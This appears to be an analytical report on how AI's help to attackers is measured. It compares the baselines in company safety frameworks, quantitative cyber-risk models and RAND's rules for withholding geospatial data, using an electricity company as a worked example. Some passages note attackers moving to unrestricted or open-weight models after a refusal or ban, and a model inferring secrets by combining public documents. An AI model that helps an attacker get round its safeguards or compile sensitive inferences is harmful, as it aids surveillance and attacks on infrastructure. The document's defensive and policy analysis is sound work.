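How much easier AI makes an attack depends on what it is compared with, and companies and researchers have chosen very different baselines. In guessing where Twitter users live, Anthropic's best model came 36 times closer than a rule that always guesses New York, but perhaps only six times closer than a program from 2012.

### One task, five baselines

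Suppose an operator has a week to search 40,000 private messages for people with money trouble. The messages are in Arabic, which the operator can't read. With a new AI model, the operator correctly identifies 240 people. The table gives the uplift ratio U (performance with the model divided by performance without it) for five baselines, using invented figures.

| What the operator has without the new model | People correctly identified | U |
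|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 0 | No finite value |
| A search engine | 2 | 120 |
| Specialist analytics software | 40 | 6 |
| Any tool available in 2021 | 48 | 5 |
| The AI models already available | 200 | 1.2 |

With printouts and a dictionary, the operator finds nobody in a week, so the model seems to provide a completely new capability by comparison. A search engine can't search private messages, but it can supply the Arabic word for "debt", which the operator can then look for in the printouts. Analytics software can translate the messages roughly, search them for keywords and show who talks to whom. It finds people who mention debt, but not a man who says he has sold his van and moved in with his brother. The 2021 baseline also includes early language models such as GPT-3, so it already contains some AI. The new model looks almost harmless when measured against today's other models,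 because they do nearly as well.

The result depends on the attacker as much as on the tools. At 15 words per message, someone who reads Arabic at 250 words a minute could read the whole collection in 40 hours. If that reader also found 240 people, without using any digital tools, U would be 1 instead of infinite. A police force may also own analytics software that a lone criminal could not afford, so the software belongs in the police force's baseline but not in the criminal's.

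### What AI companies compare their models with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches that threshold if, compared with this baseline, it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating known threats. Because the baseline ignores what the tools cost, it may understate how much a model helps an attacker who could not have paid for them.

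The 2021 baseline is still in use. It appears again in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said then that the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August, after finding that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the older framework. Most of the older framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing thresholds.

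OpenAI's policy is to track a type of danger only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not already produce the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that experts could always carry out can therefore count as new if AI makes it cheaper, larger in scale or available to new attackers. But OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level for qualitatively new threats with no ready precedent. A model that makes an old kind of attack much easier needs safeguards before release, while one that creates a new kind also needs them during development.

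The governance framework has a similar scale for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier gives either no more help than publicly available resources or material help with known methods. A model in the middle tier removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The extortion campaign against 17 organisations used familiar methods, which suggests the lowest tier, but one person did work that would once have taken a team. Claude Code's tier would depend partly on whether a shortage of staff was a bottleneck or only an expense, and the continuity and novelty views disagree about that.

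Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later baseline year than OpenAI's. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers those whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of the world's leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between 2021 and 2023, so the same model would probably show less uplift against Anthropic's baseline than against OpenAI's.

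Anthropic's baseline also includes a specialist whom the attackers would have to recruit. This helps in deciding whether AI only saves attackers money, because a team with millions of dollars may still be unable to persuade any such specialist to help. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to track the threat more closely. For known chemical and biological weapons, the policy's test is whether the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, but it doesn't specify a year or set of tools for comparison.

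| Rule | Comparison |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: help for novices with known biological or chemical weapons | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI: AI that speeds up the company's own research | OpenAI's researchers as they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI: lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Public information or search engines |
| OpenAI: lowest tier for cyberattacks | Publicly available resources |
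| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | None stated |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023, and the specialists a team would have to recruit |

Other documents word the comparison differently. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the test is whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, while xAI refers to publicly available research or tools. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for attackers. It also lets developers assess a model less thoroughly if it is at least as safe as one already fully assessed, so the baseline in that case is another AI model. The US standards agency NIST recommended a marginal-risk approach in its January 2025 draft guidance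 on misuse.

These company thresholds mostly concern disasters. OpenAI's main policy counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its governance framework uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Neither company sets a threshold for sorting stolen messages or identifying pseudonymous users. Both try to prevent such misuse through other policies, but researchers have no agreed baseline for measuring AI's help with surveillance.

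### The case against blaming AI

Much of the debate about baselines goes back to the 2024 framework for open models by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They objected to studies that found a model could provide dangerous information but did not check whether people could get the same information from the internet. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that it was insufficient to establish how much open models added to the risk from existing technology. This conclusion does not show that the added risk was small.

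Their framework has six steps. Here is how it might work for a criminal who has stolen a company's emails, using what Carlini and colleagues found in the Enron collection:

1. **Identify the threat.** The criminal wants passwords to sell and secrets to use for blackmail.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Conventional software already finds many passwords, and a person can read a few mailboxes.
3. **List the existing defences.** Two-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, but little protects a secret the criminal already has.
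4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** A model found about twice as many passwords as the conventional tool, and it also inferred the affair.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** A company can reset its passwords, but an employee can't take back a secret.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Nobody knows how many victims would pay, or how soon the analysis will be cheap enough to be worth doing.

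The added risk is modest for passwords and larger for secrets, even though the same kind of model reads the same emails. A study that tested only whether the model could find sensitive information would miss this difference. Comparing the model with earlier tools also matters for assigning blame. If a thief uses an AI model to find a password that a simple pattern search would have found, the model made little difference to the theft.

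But researchers who estimate the existing risk have to choose a baseline date. In 2024, they could compare a model with the tools people had before chatbots. Existing tools now include many powerful models, and comparing each new model with its predecessors creates a different problem.

### When the baseline moves

Suppose attackers succeed in 10% of their attempts, and each new model raises that rate by a fifth. A developer adds safeguards only if a model raises the rate by more than a quarter.

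| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | – | – |
| First | 12.0% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 14.4% | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 17.3% | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | 20.7% | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | 24.9% | 20% | 149% |

If each release raises attackers' success rate by 20% over the one before, no release exceeds a 25% threshold when the developer compares it with its predecessor. Yet after five releases, attackers succeed about two and a half times as often as they did at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). If the developer had kept the original baseline, the second release would have exceeded the threshold. The problem is worse if the releases come from five companies, since each can truthfully report that its own model added little to what was already available.

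*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of twelve AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. It warns that this could let standards weaken across the industry. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, though this could have causes other than measuring risk against competitors. The review predates the policies' 2026 versions.

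A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes less informative as it ages. If a sixth model gave attackers no more help than the fifth, it would still score 2.49 against the starting point, and a developer might attribute the accumulated effect of earlier models to the new one. Once every new model passes the threshold, the threshold no longer helps anyone decide which models need more attention.

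Testing against an old baseline gets harder over time. A researcher can ask a comparison group not to use chatbots, but can't give the group the internet of 2021. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and people have published guides and software written with AI. Even people who have never used a chatbot may have learned from one indirectly. A trial today is therefore more likely to measure what AI adds to the current internet than what it adds to the tools of 2021.

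### If attackers can use another model

Companies have a practical reason to compare their models with what is already available. A refusal prevents little harm if another model fulfils the same request. The attacker in the Cisco Talos logs, for example, switched to an unrestricted model after a refusal. The open-weight model Kimi K3 did nearly as well as the leading models at locating people from their tweets, so restricting only the leading models would leave attackers with a good substitute.

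OpenAI's policy allows for this. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

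The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one down. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of harmful requests and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 41% and still be more protective than the rival. Other companies with the same rule could do the same, and the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. The requirement not to increase overall risk offers some protection, but it is weakest when attackers can easily switch to the rival's model.

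Anthropic also changed its approach in 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument serves the interests of a company that wants to keep developing AI, though that does not make it wrong.

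Anthropic requires itself to publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards if it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

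The argument about substitutes and the objection to a moving baseline can both be right, because the most useful baseline depends on who is making the decision. In the example of the five releases, if the fifth developer withholds its model, attackers can still use the fourth, so their success rate is 20.7% instead of 24.9%, a difference of about 4 percentage points. If all five developers had withheld their models, the rate would have stayed at 10%, about 15 points below 24.9%. A company deciding alone can affect only the 4 points, while a government that regulates all five companies, or an agreement among them, can affect all 15.

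The argument about substitutes also depends on the other model being as good for the attacker's purpose. A model with similar test scores may be worse at Arabic, cost more to run or need computers that the attacker doesn't have. A developer can also strengthen the safeguards on a substitute it hosts, or withdraw it, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The case for loosening safeguards is therefore stronger when the substitute is open-weight than when its developer could still restrict it.

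### Putting numbers on uplift

A threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, but some researchers want to know how large the uplift is. Anthropic considers speed, scale and depth when it investigates real attacks. As an example of speed, its September 2026 report describes one of the suspected ShinyHunters break-ins, in which the attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. As an example of scale, attackers in another operation took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. As an example of depth, the Russian espionage group spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system and worked out its design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product.

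All these figures describe what attackers did with AI. The company says little about what they could have done with earlier tools, only that even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators. This is an informed judgement, but it doesn't include a number that could be used to calculate uplift. Its baseline is also recent, so it isn't comparable with a measurement against the tools of 2021.

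Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate both sides of the comparison. They argue that company thresholds measure what a model can do but not the harm that results, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Their baseline is attackers who use little or no AI. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they estimate the expected damage in a year:

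damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The example below uses invented figures.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $18,000 | 0.9 |
| Expected damage each year | $1,000,000 | $3,240,000 | 3.24 |

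Murray and colleagues call the increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift". Here it is (150 × 20) ÷ (100 × 10), or 3. "Efficacy uplift" is the increase in the chance of success, which is 1.2 here. They also consider "target uplift", which means attackers can go after larger or better-defended victims. The damage per success falls slightly here because cheaper attacks make smaller victims worth attacking too.

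Nearly all of the extra damage in the example comes from volume. An evaluator who gave attackers a fixed task and measured only how often they succeeded would find a gain of 20%, even though expected damage more than tripled. Volume uplift is therefore a better test of the claim that AI makes old attacks possible at a new scale. It also counts people who would not have attacked without AI, which a trial with a fixed number of participants cannot do.

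Finding numbers to put into the formula is difficult. Murray and colleagues took their baseline figures from threat intelligence and past cases, and had an expert review each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how attackers' results would change if AI models reached certain scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts gave their estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They did this for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the others, the researchers used language models in place of the experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

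A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a random value for each quantity from its estimated range, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times to give a range of possible damage instead of a single figure. For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more.

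The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about the chance of success, which can't exceed 100%. This is a particular problem for volume uplift, which multiplies two of the most uncertain quantities. An expert who thinks AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.2 and the attempts per attacker by 1.5 would estimate volume uplift at 1.8, while one who thinks the figures are 3 and 5 would estimate it at 15. The disagreement also grew as the hacking tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models.

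The language models usually predicted less uplift than the human experts and gave narrower ranges, but a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree.

Their method would need several changes before it could measure AI's help with large collections of personal data. Scores on hacking tests are weak evidence of how well a model reads private messages or matches accounts. The method also measures damage in dollars, which works for extortion but not for a secret police force that uses AI to investigate ten times as many people. Researchers could instead count how many people the police wrongly identify, question or imprison, but they would need police records.

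## What should security planners do with the answer?

A company that runs a power network doesn't have to decide whether AI's help to attackers is new in general. It needs to know whether a particular attack on its network used to take too much work, and whether it still does. A planner can find out in six steps:

1. Name the harm and the attacker who might want to cause it.
2. List everything the attacker would have to do.
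3. Find the step that this attacker lacks the people, skill or money to do today.
4. Ask whether an AI model that the attacker can get would do that step.
5. Check what would still hold the attacker back.
6. Choose a measure that strengthens a remaining limit or restores the one that AI removed.

If an attacker could already do every step of an attack, AI only saves them money. If one step was out of reach and a model now does it, the planner should treat the attack as new, even if a richer attacker could have carried it out decades ago. A sensible baseline is the date when the company last reviewed its defences, because it planned them for the attackers of that time.

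### An electricity company reviews its documents

Suppose an electricity company has 12 sites and has published 4,000 documents, including planning notices, tenders, job adverts and annual reports. They average 5,000 words, or 20 million in all. The company fears that a criminal gang seeking a ransom, or a foreign intelligence service preparing for a conflict, could cause a power cut lasting several days. States do attack power networks. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the UK and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's grid in December 2025, which could have cut off 500,000 people if it had worked.

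One person reading 250 words a minute would need 1,333 hours, or about 33 working weeks, to read everything. A model working at the speed of Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's account-matching test would need about 99 hours, or ten hours if ten copies worked at once.

| Step | Criminal gang | Foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the documents | Easy before AI | Easy before AI |
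| Read and combine them | Too much work before AI, feasible now | Affordable before AI for a few companies, now for many |
| Check that the details are current | Difficult without visiting or knowing an insider | Has staff who can do this |
| Get into the company's systems | Depends on the company's defences | Depends on the company's defences |
| Cause a long power cut | Probably lacks the engineering knowledge, though AI may supply some | Probably has the knowledge |

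The gang is limited by how many documents it can read, and AI removes that limit. But the gang may not need the documents, since it can lock any computers it breaks into and demand payment. In that case, removing documents would do little to stop it. The intelligence service has more use for the documents, and AI mainly lets it study more companies. Anthropic likewise argues that AI could help well-resourced attackers use data they already hold but have lacked the staff to analyse.

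The company has to decide which documents to withhold. Whatever it decides, it has good reason to strengthen its systems' defences, because the difficulty of getting in still limits both attackers.

### RAND's three questions

US agencies faced that decision after September 2001, when they hurriedly removed maps and other information from their websites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked RAND how to judge what was sensitive. RAND answered in 2004 with *Mapping the Risks*, a study of geospatial information, which includes maps, coordinates, aerial images and written descriptions of places.

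RAND's researchers first worked out what attackers would need to know by imagining attacks on a range of targets. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and projects that published geospatial information. From these they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to be sensitive, and proposed three questions for officials to ask about any dataset:

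1. Would it help an attacker choose a target or plan an attack?
2. Could the attacker easily get the same information elsewhere, including by visiting the site?
3. Would the gain in security from removing it outweigh what the public would lose?

Fewer than 6% of the datasets, or at most 37, seemed potentially useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, or at most six, were both useful and hard to replace, and agencies had already taken those down or put them behind passwords. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. They did not rule out that some federal data gave attackers a special benefit, but concluded that such data was probably scarce.

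The numbers were low partly because attackers have many alternatives. The researchers sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government and found the same or better information from companies, universities, local governments and private citizens. An attacker who lacks a floor plan can also choose a different target or a method that doesn't need one. There was plenty of information for choosing a target but little of the current, detailed kind needed to plan an attack. RAND made an exception for data that reveals a little-known weak point on which a whole network depends, like the cables on Gorman's map.

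The following year, the Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping data across US agencies, turned RAND's questions into a procedure. Its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) allow an organisation to safeguard data only if the data would help an attacker, the information is unavailable elsewhere and the security risk outweighs the public benefit. The organisation should then try to change the data before restricting access, but it must not publish false information. It might blur an image or replace a daily inventory of chemicals with a yearly average, though visible blurring can draw attention to the place it wants to hide.

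The guidelines also warn that security advisers tend to overestimate the danger, because they may not know what else is public. Some information that helps attackers also protects the public. Someone who lives beside a chemical storage site, for example, has good reason to ask whether it holds 20 pounds or 50,000. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025) still offers the procedure to airports as a model.

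### When each document is harmless alone

RAND's study excluded the new, sensitive information that an attacker might create by combining sources, though the researchers acknowledged that this was possible. In 2004, the attacker would have needed someone to read the sources and notice which ones fitted together.

Suppose the electricity company keeps secret which of its 12 sites has the backup control room. A job advert for the control room mentions the north, where the company has six sites. A cleaning contract shows that four sites, including the one with the control room, have staff overnight. A planning notice shows that three sites, again including that one, are getting new generators.

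| Documents the attacker combines | Sites that still fit |
|---|---|
| Job advert | 6 |
| Cleaning contract | 4 |
| Planning notice | 3 |
| Any two of the documents | 2 |
| All three | 1 |

An official who asked RAND's first question about each document would probably approve all three. Checking every combination by hand is impossible, because 4,000 documents make about 8 million pairs and 10.7 billion sets of three.

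The first question still works if the company asks it about the whole collection. It could write down what it wants to keep secret, give a model all 4,000 documents and see whether the model can work out those secrets. To find out which documents matter, it would have to remove them in groups and repeat the test. If it removed them one at a time, two adverts that both mention the north would each seem unimportant, because removing either leaves the clue in place. The company should also repeat the test with newer models, since next year's model may succeed where this year's fails.

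RAND's second question, whether the information is available elsewhere, has a similar weakness. If two agencies publish the same map, each can truthfully answer yes, and neither removes it. The Federal Geographic Data Committee saw this problem and advised organisations with similar data to agree on what to do, because a safeguard works only if they all adopt it.

AI changes the answers to all three questions. More documents become useful to an attacker, since each may supply a missing clue. But withholding any one document protects fewer secrets, because a model can often infer the same fact from a photograph, an old tender or an employee's online profile. To hide a fact reliably, the company has to remove more documents, so the public loses more.

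Removing the region from the job advert would be cheap and would help, because it would leave an attacker with two possible sites. But the old advert may survive in a web archive, and two sites are few enough for an intelligence service to visit. The company should plan its security on the assumption that a determined attacker will find the control room.

### Rules on compilations

Some rules already treat a collection as more sensitive than its parts. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that association or relationship meets the usual standard for classification. If the electricity company were a government agency, the link between the site and the control room might qualify.

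The US Justice Department took a simpler approach in a 2025 rule on selling or transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and several other countries. The rule applies once a collection exceeds a given size, such as precise locations for more than 1,000 devices or health data on more than 10,000 people. A company can easily tell whether it has exceeded the threshold, but size is a poor guide to what a model can infer. Location data for 900 chosen people, such as a power company's engineers, could be more useful to a spy than data for 2,000 people picked at random.

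These rules bind whoever holds the collection, so they help little when the parts are public and an attacker can compile them privately without permission. Practical obscurity used to protect these public documents, because a person would have had to read them all.

The Federal Geographic Data Committee left decisions about combined data largely to the people who combine it. It advised them to put the result through the same procedure and to ask the suppliers of any sensitive source whether the new dataset is also sensitive. This is reasonable advice for government mapmakers, but a spy combining the data would have no reason to follow it.

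### What officials expect

Official warnings about AI mostly concern computer break-ins. In a 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would enable more states and other groups to use AI for such break-ins. On the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%.

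In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its latest annual review, published on 3 November 2026, the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. It also judges that a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure using AI-powered malware is highly likely by 2028.

Constantin reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or flaws in remote-access services. Richard Horne, who leads the agency, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us," according to The Straits Times' *UK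 must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). He blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a scale "that was once unimaginable". Horne agrees with the continuity view about methods but comes close to the novelty view about scale.

When the review came out, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software built for authorised security tests, often with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The main program, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission. The NCSC added that the attackers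 had exploited no new weaknesses, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

On 1 December the NCSC's tone became more urgent. Two AI models had solved the hardest practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although its designers had planted no flaw for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. The result weakens any plan that relies on attackers lacking expert help, though a working power grid, unlike a practice network, has staff who may notice an intruder.

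### The case that catastrophe is unlikely

Some researchers think the most alarming predictions are exaggerated. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, written shortly after Anthropic reported the extortion campaign against 17 organisations in 2025, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI used past losses to support this view. He said NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, caused $10 billion in damage, and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Bruce Schneier said he was not worried because, in the long run, defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before a product is released.

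Halstead's and Schneier's doubts about what AI could do are now outdated, because models have improved greatly, as the AISI result shows. Halstead thought that breaking into the most important infrastructure required a very high level of capability, and Schneier said that models did not do well when given the general task of breaking into a network. Halstead's point about past losses doesn't depend on how good the models are, and it still holds. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which the NCSC says held back British economic growth, cost the company about £196 million directly.

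Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that past losses are a poor guide to a technology that people have never used in this way. She fears people may feel safer than they are. Her objection is a good reason not to rule out a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

Ordinary attacks can also do great harm together. Malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research that the NCSC cites. If AI doubled the number of attacks and nothing else changed, the cost would rise to £29.4 billion, even if no attack came close to NotPetya. A planner can accept Halstead's argument and still expect many more break-ins. The argument also doesn't cover surveillance, whose victims may lose their freedom rather than money.

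### What each measure misses

| Measure | Where it helps most | What it misses | Does the case for it depend on novelty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting data release | Facts that nobody has yet published | Copies, archives and other people's data | Yes, for free text; no, for tables of identifying details |
| Model safeguards and account bans | Attackers who need a model that its developer hosts | Open-weight models and models that attackers run themselves | Largely |
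| Detection | Break-ins that leave traces | Analysis of public or already stolen data | No |
| Hardening | Common ways into a system | Slow adopters, and facts that are already public | No |
| AI for defenders | Finding flaws and suspicious activity quickly | Organisations that don't install the fixes | No, but novelty makes it more urgent |

Anthropic has added classifiers, programs that screen how people use its models, to block surveillance and weapons work. These may stop an attacker who depends on Claude, but an attacker can switch to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. An account ban can also come too late. The surveillance platform in Mali kept running on local models after its account was banned.

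An example with invented figures shows how much such substitutes matter. Suppose safeguards stop 90% of attackers who try to use a hosted model, and 70% of those stopped switch to an open-weight model, with which they find 80% as many victims. They then do 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of the original harm, so the safeguards prevent about 40% of it instead of 90%. Even that reduction may be well worth having, especially if the safeguards cause few problems for the developer's users. The benefit is smaller on the continuity view, because attackers who lose access to AI can do much of the same work with older tools.

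Detection works well against current attack agents because their exhaustive searches are conspicuous, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. Detection won't help when someone downloads a company's annual reports and has a model read them at home. An organisation might notice one visitor copying its whole website, but not a thousand visitors who each take a few pages, or someone who uses an archived copy.

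Hardening means closing the routes attackers use, for example by installing updates, requiring a second proof of identity at login and taking systems off the internet. It is useful whoever the attacker is, and whether a person or an AI agent carries out the attack. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise describes effective security controls as the best line of defence against the flaws AI is uncovering.

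But many organisations do very little of this. Besides the low figures for updates and two-factor authentication, Murphy and Stone cite a finding that only 19% of UK businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year. Suppose a control stops 90% of attacks on anyone who uses it, but only 40% of organisations use it. If attackers choose victims at random, the control prevents 36% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If they move on to the other 60% of organisations whenever they fail, it may prevent almost none. Murphy and Stone add that slow adopters will have to do more than catch up with today's best-defended companies, because AI will shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack. Software makers could help by turning protections on by default, so that even customers who never think about security have them.

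Defenders can also use AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes uses such as strengthening systems and detecting threats. Some of this is already happening on a large scale. Horne said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Each fix protects only the computers it is installed on. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable enough.

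Limiting data release is the measure that depends most on whether AI's help to attackers is new. If it continues large-scale data processing, the electricity company only needs to check its spreadsheets for staff names, addresses and equipment lists, as it should have done 20 years ago. If the help is new, the company also has to check its ordinary prose.

The company could spend most of its budget on securing logins, installing updates, exposing less to the internet, and planning how to restore power if those defences fail. These measures would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to add nothing new. The company should also reword future job adverts, which costs almost nothing. It should withdraw years of old tenders only if its own test shows that they reveal something important, that an outsider could not easily find it elsewhere, and that suppliers and the public can manage without them.
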